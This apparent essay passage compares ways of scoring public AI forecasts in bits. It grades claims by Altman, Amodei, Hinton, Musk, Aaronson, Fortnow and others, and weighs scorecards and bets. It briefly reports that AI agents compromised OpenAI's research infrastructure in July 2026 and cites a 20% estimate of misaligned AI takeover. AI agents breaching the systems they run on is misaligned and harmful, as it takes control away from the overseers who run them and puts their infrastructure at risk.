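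Some respondents seem to have forecast the award of a prize, but the question's criteria ask for a report of a solution and don't mention a prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the institute's summary of the answers, notes that many of those with low forecasts cited Clay's rule that at least two years must pass between a solution's publication and a prize. They thought this made the first two deadlines almost impossible to meet. If the question did require a prize, the Riemann proof could not count before November 2028, and the answer for 2027 would be NO. The expert who said 10% would then score −0.15 bits for that deadline. If the answer is YES, the same forecast scores −3.32 bits.

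A YES for 2027 would also settle the other two deadlines, so scoring all three answers separately would count the same surprise three times. One such event couldn't show that the experts were badly calibrated, but it would show that people who said 50% for 2027 had the better forecast on this question, by 2.3 bits.

Other forecasts about the same problems are worded differently. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work on its own and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge's proof doesn't meet those terms, because he worked on it with Claude. In *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, isinlor (2020) set no early deadline and asked only whether AI would solve the next problem. That forecast has stood at 38%.

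The forecast with the best score is the least informative. Metaculus' question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023) had a deadline of July 2025. The community gave a probability of 0.1% and the question resolved NO, so the forecast got a nearly perfect log score of −0.001 bits. Anyone who agreed with the community got the same score and no credit for beating it. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem 14 months after the deadline.

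## AI forecasts that never committed to anything checkable

People in surveys and tournaments answer questions that somebody else wrote. Most public forecasts about AI come from interviews, blog posts and company announcements, where speakers choose their own words and can leave out whatever would let a listener check them later. To treat such statements alike, an evaluator can take each one through the same steps:

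1. Copy the original words and the date.
2. List what is missing, such as a definition, a measure, a date or a probability.
3. Write down the most and least favorable readings that a reasonable listener could have had at the time.
4. Look for a baseline from the same date.
5. Give credit in bits only if every natural reading leads to the same verdict. If nothing in the statement hints at a probability, use the baseline's, which earns zero.

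Here are twelve statements from company leaders, other people impressed by AI's progress, skeptics, and people worried about catastrophe.

| Speaker | Date | Statement | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | September 2024 | "possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days" | Definition, date, probability |
| Altman | January 2025 | In 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | Measure, probability |
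| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | March 2025 | In three to six months, AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" | Whose code, measure, probability |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | "we have now reached the goal" of an automated research intern | A test fixed in advance |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | Measure |
| Elon Musk | 2024 | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Definition, probability |
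| Scott Aaronson | November 2026 | "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far" | Date, probability |
| Gary Marcus | Late 2025 | The technology behind AI agents will never do what companies promised | Definition |
| Taylor Lunt | 2025 | By the end of 2027, "Nothing particularly scary happens" | Definition, probability |
| Lance Fortnow | December 2026 | "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine" | Fixed date, probability |
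| Ryan Greenblatt | October 2025 | About a 20% chance that misaligned AI will "literally take over the world within 10 years" | Exact definition |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2022 | At least a 16% chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Nothing |

The remaining steps give these results.

| Statement | Most favorable reading | Least favorable reading | Baseline | Credit |
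|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, superintelligence | AI makes discoveries that people couldn't | AI far exceeds people at everything by 2030 | None | Nothing to score |
| Altman, agents | Coding agents change software companies | Mass layoffs or a productivity boom | 10% for the harsh reading, ten months late | Nothing to score |
| Amodei | Some teams at Anthropic | All code everywhere | Under 30%, supplied afterwards | About −1.1 bits |
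| OpenAI | Does some long tasks with help | Does most long tasks alone | None | Nothing to score |
| Hinton | Better at one kind of scan | Replaces radiologists | None | Nothing to score |
| Musk | Knows more subjects than anyone | Beats every expert at everything | None | Zero at best |
| Aaronson | Within decades | Within a year or two | None | Nothing to score |
| Marcus | Language models with nothing added | Any agent built around one | None | Nothing to score |
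| Lunt | No disaster | No serious incident | None | Nothing to score |
| Fortnow | No proof for a few years | No proof for several decades | None | Nothing to score |
| Greenblatt | Much the same | Much the same | None agreed | Open until October 2035 |
| Yudkowsky | The same | The same | Under 8% | At least +1 bit |

### A forecast that a fair reading can rescue

Amodei made his forecast about code in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Its six-month window ended in September 2025. He didn't say whose code he meant, or whether AI-written code that programmers discard would count.

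Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, checked the forecast that October in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, using public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which gave the forecast an F. The first two figures below are Claude's estimates, and the others are Greenblatt's.

| Which code | Share written by AI, fall 2025 |
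|---|---|
| Code that goes into use, everywhere | 20–25% |
| All code, everywhere | About 40% |
| Code that Anthropic staff merge into shared projects | About 50% |
| Any useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Closer to 90% than to 50% |
| Merged code on a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% |

Claude's figures may be far off, but the true share would have to be more than twice as high to change the verdict. In the interview, Amodei was discussing the future of programming jobs, and nothing in the passage limits the forecast to his own company, so the natural reading is that it covers code everywhere. A more charitable reading is that it covers only code merged at Anthropic. The forecast failed under both readings. It succeeds only if we count throwaway scripts or pick the best teams, and few listeners in March would have understood it that way.

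Amodei picked such a reading afterwards. He told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams but not uniformly.

Amodei never gave a probability for the forecast, but "three to six months" suggests one. Greenblatt takes it to mean a 50% chance within about four and a half months, and infers from this a 65% chance within six. He also guesses that he would have outscored Amodei by a little over one bit, which implies that Greenblatt would have given the forecast a probability below 30%. With a baseline of 25%, the credit depends on the probability as follows.

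| Amodei's probability | Credit after the miss | Credit if he had been right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.58 bits | +1.00 |
| 65% | −1.10 bits | +1.38 |
| 90% | −2.91 bits | +1.85 |

Amodei loses in every row, so the unstated probability affects only the size of his loss. The baseline is the weakest part of this calculation because Greenblatt supplied it after the deadline.

Marking a forecast wrong because it missed its deadline also hides how close it came. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, put the share of the company's code written by AI at "pretty much 100%". If he was counting merged code, Anthropic passed 90% between seven and eleven months after the forecast. With a deadline of December 2025 instead of September, the forecast might have been correct for Anthropic's own code. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), written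 by a blogger who had expected to laugh at the forecast on its anniversary, concluded that Amodei was wrong mainly in being too simple.

Amodei had also said that within twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all code. Nobody can score a claim that something "may" happen, but this half of the forecast matches what happened at Anthropic better than the half he committed to. In 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". With a margin that wide, almost no forecast for the next six months could be judged wrong.

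### A forecast that no reading can rescue

Altman's sentence about superintelligence continued, "it may take longer, but I'm confident we'll get there." Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, calculated that 2,000 days is five and a half years and 5,000 is just under 14. Those figures would put the deadline in March 2030 or June 2038. Stretching the phrase to 9,000 days would move it to May 2049.

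Choosing any of these dates as the deadline for Altman's forecast contradicts him, because he said superintelligence may take longer. His forecast is consistent with it arriving in 2030 or in 2060.

The definition of superintelligence can also change. According to Fortune (2025), Altman said in September 2025 that AI would soon plausibly make scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own", and that this would start to feel like superintelligence. By that standard, superintelligence may already be here, since OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem about 700 days after his blog post. But people might eventually have solved it without AI, and nobody can check whether they would have.

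If a panel tried to score him anyway, it could use the June 2026 expert survey for a rough baseline of 5% by March 2030 and 18% by June 2038. But the survey came more than a year too late and concerned AGI, which should be easier to reach than superintelligence.

| Panel's reading | Credit if it happens | Credit if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% by March 2030 | +3.32 bits | −0.93 |
| 50% by June 2038 | +1.47 bits | −0.71 |
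| 5% by March 2030 | 0 | 0 |

Altman's sentence doesn't favor any row over the others. "Possible" can mean almost no chance, so even the last row, in which he told his audience nothing new, is a fair interpretation. The panel would therefore be writing the forecast that it then scored, whereas with Amodei it would be filling in a detail.

### Verdicts that depend on the reading

Hinton, a pioneer of the deep learning behind today's AI, said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them. AI Forecast Ledger grades this forecast by employment, as a hit if demand for radiologists or their number had fallen by about 2021 and as a miss if the profession kept growing. The number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, so the forecast is a miss.

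But Hinton's forecast was about performance. If AI had read scans better than radiologists by 2021 and hospitals had hired more radiologists anyway, his forecast would have been right even though his advice was wrong. He didn't say which scans he meant, or whether AI had to beat the average radiologist or the best one. If we take "completely obvious" as 99% and a coin flip as the baseline, his forecast scores 1 bit under a test that AI passed and −5.6 bits under one that it failed.

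Altman's forecast about agents had a date, and several people have called it a failure. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Newport describes an OpenAI agent that spent 14 minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu. He accepts that coding agents had become impressive, but wanted to see the same for other kinds of work. The prediction market *Is Sam Altman right that we will see AI agents materially change* set a stricter test, requiring either mass layoffs that news outlets attributed to AI or productivity growth above 5%. In November 2025, traders gave that a 10% chance.

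Altman wrote only that the first agents may "materially change the output of companies", and software companies that relied on coding agents in 2025 could meet that condition. Because he wrote "may", even a year without any agents wouldn't have contradicted him. AI Forecast Ledger lists the forecast as missed, which treats "may" as "will".

OpenAI's statement about its research intern reports a success instead of predicting one, but here too, whether it succeeded depends on the definition of "intern". Harvey's *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (2025) reported the original goal as an "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026. That month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defined an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's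 *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade.

"Can" is easy to satisfy, because a system that has done something once can do it. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. OpenAI met the goal if an intern may ask for help, but probably missed it if an intern must usually finish alone. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so it still has time to publish a test and a required success rate before it knows the result.

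The wording of Musk's forecast in the table is AI Forecast Ledger's summary. It is hard to find a reading that earns him credit. "Smarter" could mean knowing about more subjects than any person, but language models already did so when he made the forecast, so a baseline forecast would have given it a probability near 100%. Under more demanding readings he was wrong. By September 2025 he expected AI to surpass the smartest human "by next year", which moved the date to 2026 (Fortune, 2025).

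By contrast, Newport reports that Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, said the language models behind AI agents would never be able to do what companies had promised. That claim is risky, because a single capable agent could refute it at any time and no date can prove it right. But if a capable agent combines a language model with other software, Marcus can avoid refutation by saying that the other software made the difference. His best-known phrase, that deep learning "is hitting a wall", describes the present and gives no date.

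In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a reply to *AI 2027*, the programmer Lunt predicts that nothing particularly scary will happen, apart from the "hype-driven scariness" already seen in 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and later paused some training for two weeks. Many people would find that scary, but Lunt could answer that nobody got hurt, so the prediction is hard to score.

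Other items on the list are much easier to check. Lunt expected the market for AI companions to at least double, and AI to be able to beat a wide variety of video games it hadn't played before. Lunt also predicted that AI would still be unable to "generate important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident". The proofs about Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis refuted this more than a year before the deadline. A reviewer who graded only the checkable items would record a clear miss on breakthroughs and leave out the vaguer prediction.

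### "Not far" and "not in my lifetime"

P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no, or P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which researchers had considered a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The next day OpenAI released a result on matrix multiplication that Aaronson had never expected to be much easier than P ≠ NP. He then wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far" (Aaronson, 2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*).

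Fortnow, who works in the same field, disagreed a week later in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). He told readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon, and stood by his old prediction that he wouldn't live to see a proof.

A proof in 2050 would make both predictions right if "not far" covers 30 years and Fortnow lives for another 20. Fortnow's prediction at least has a deadline, his death, although nobody knows when that will be.

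They could make the disagreement scorable by each giving a probability for one question, such as whether a computer-checked proof that P ≠ NP will be public by the end of 2030. Suppose Aaronson said 60% and Fortnow said 5%. A proof by then would put Aaronson ahead by 3.6 bits, and no proof would put Fortnow ahead by 1.2 bits.

Neither Aaronson nor Fortnow seems to be avoiding a test. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson says that the evening before the proof came out, someone at dinner asked him whether AI would need several more years to find one. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things anymore. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalled writing in 2022 that AI was a long way from being able to fill in the details of his proofs. He could have defended that forecast, since "a long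 way" had no date, but he wrote that he had failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself in under five years.

Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, judged his forecasts about the Unique Games Conjecture, another famous problem in the field, equally strictly. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011 and was wrong. In 2016 he expected one by 2026 and was right. In January 2026 he expected one by 2046, and AI found it within months. He called himself "right literally but wrong really", because he had been thinking of 10 to 20 years. A hit rate would count the 2046 forecast as a success. If he had stated his probabilities for each year, a log score would have penalized him heavily.

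### Who ends up on a scorecard

The August 15, 2026 issue of AI Forecast Ledger listed 12 forecasts. Five had settled, one as a hit and four as misses, for a hit rate of 20%. The misses were Hinton's, Amodei's, Musk's and Altman's forecast about agents. Of the seven still open, one was on track and six were pending.

All four misses came from people who said AI would achieve something by a certain date. The most skeptical forecast on the list, AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is about a decade away, was still pending, so the scorecard had no settled forecast from a skeptic. It could add forecasts from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has published "no earlier than" dates since 2018 and reviews them every January.

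The grading rules also need scrutiny, because employment may not have been the right test of what Hinton said. Two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, agreed with the verdict on him, but their agreement doesn't show that the test was right.

The one hit came from a public wager between Yudkowsky, who is known for warning that AI could kill everyone, and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. They disagreed about whether an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's system scored 35 points out of 42 that July, exactly the gold-medal cutoff. Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16% or more and Christiano had put it below 8%, so Yudkowsky earned at least one bit relative to Christiano. But he had never said the medal was likely. If no AI had won gold, the scorecard would presumably have counted his forecast as a miss, even though it allowed up to an 84% chance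 of that outcome.

A low hit rate on such lists doesn't show that AI is progressing more slowly than people expect. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review, found that the forecasts it evaluated about 2025 had mostly overestimated AI, but warned that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. Todd compared the forecasts of whole groups and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI. Both findings can be true because striking public claims come largely from optimists.

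Scorecards like this also penalize people for being specific. Suppose two commentators know the same things and would both put 60% on each of ten events. The first states those probabilities, with dates, and the second says that all ten "could happen soon". Six of the events happen. Against a baseline of 50%, a proper score gives the first commentator 0.29 bits in total and the second zero, which slightly favors the first. But a list of hits and misses shows four failures for the first commentator and nothing for the second.

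The twelve statements show the same effect. Among the people who made them, only Amodei has a calculated loss, because he gave a percentage and a deadline. Altman's sentence about superintelligence gave listeners less information, and he incurred no loss for it. Greenblatt worried that his own article would discourage specific predictions, and promised to make a particular effort to praise company heads who make meaningful ones.

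### Listing, asking and betting

The simplest remedy is to list the unscorable claims next to the others. For each person, a scorecard could show how many statements were examined and how many could be graded. AI Prophecy Index (2025) already organizes its records by forecaster, with 22 entries each for Carl Shulman and Leopold Aschenbrenner and 12 for Ajeya Cotra. Adding a count of ungradable statements would be easy, but it would need a rule for what to include, or a critic could fill the list with offhand remarks. The rule could cover every statement about future AI from a person's last five long interviews. The label for ungradable statements should also be neutral, since there is nothing wrong with sharing a hunch on a blog.

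A second remedy is to ask forecasters for probabilities, which they may be willing to give, while the outcome is still unknown. In the interview where he made his forecast about code, Amodei also predicted models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields within two to four years, and volunteered that he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident. A follow-up question could have produced a probability for the code forecast as well. If a forecaster declines to answer, the scorecard can record that.

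Fixed surveys also set the topics. In December 2024 Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, registered her answers to the AI Digest survey about 2025. A year later she found she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. Someone who chose their own topics might have covered only one of these, and would have looked consistently too bold or too cautious.

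In a bet, both sides commit to a claim that can be checked by a set date, unlike a claim that AI will "never" do something. In December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027, with a panel of judges to decide the result. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

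If Brundage and Marcus care about the money as they would about their own winnings, Brundage should expect to gain from the bet only if he thinks AI has more than a 91% chance of succeeding. Marcus should expect to gain if he thinks it has more than a 9% chance of failing. Accepting the bet therefore required much more confidence from Brundage than from Marcus. Marcus had earlier offered Musk a $1 million bet against Musk's forecast for the end of 2025, but Musk didn't take it.

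Aaronson and Fortnow could also bet by trading a contract that pays $100 if the proof appears by the end of 2030. If Aaronson bought it from Fortnow for $30, the probabilities supposed above imply that he would expect to gain $30 and Fortnow would expect to gain $25. People who agree have no reason to bet, though, so bets can't show whether a view that nearly everyone holds is right.

Bets also work badly for catastrophes. If Greenblatt is right about an AI takeover, he may be unable to collect or spend his winnings. A skeptic could instead pay him $100 now and get a larger sum back in 2035 if no takeover has happened. With a 20% chance of never having to repay, Greenblatt could offer to return up to $125, plus ordinary interest. The extra $25 is about 2.3% a year, and the skeptic would have to trust him to repay it.
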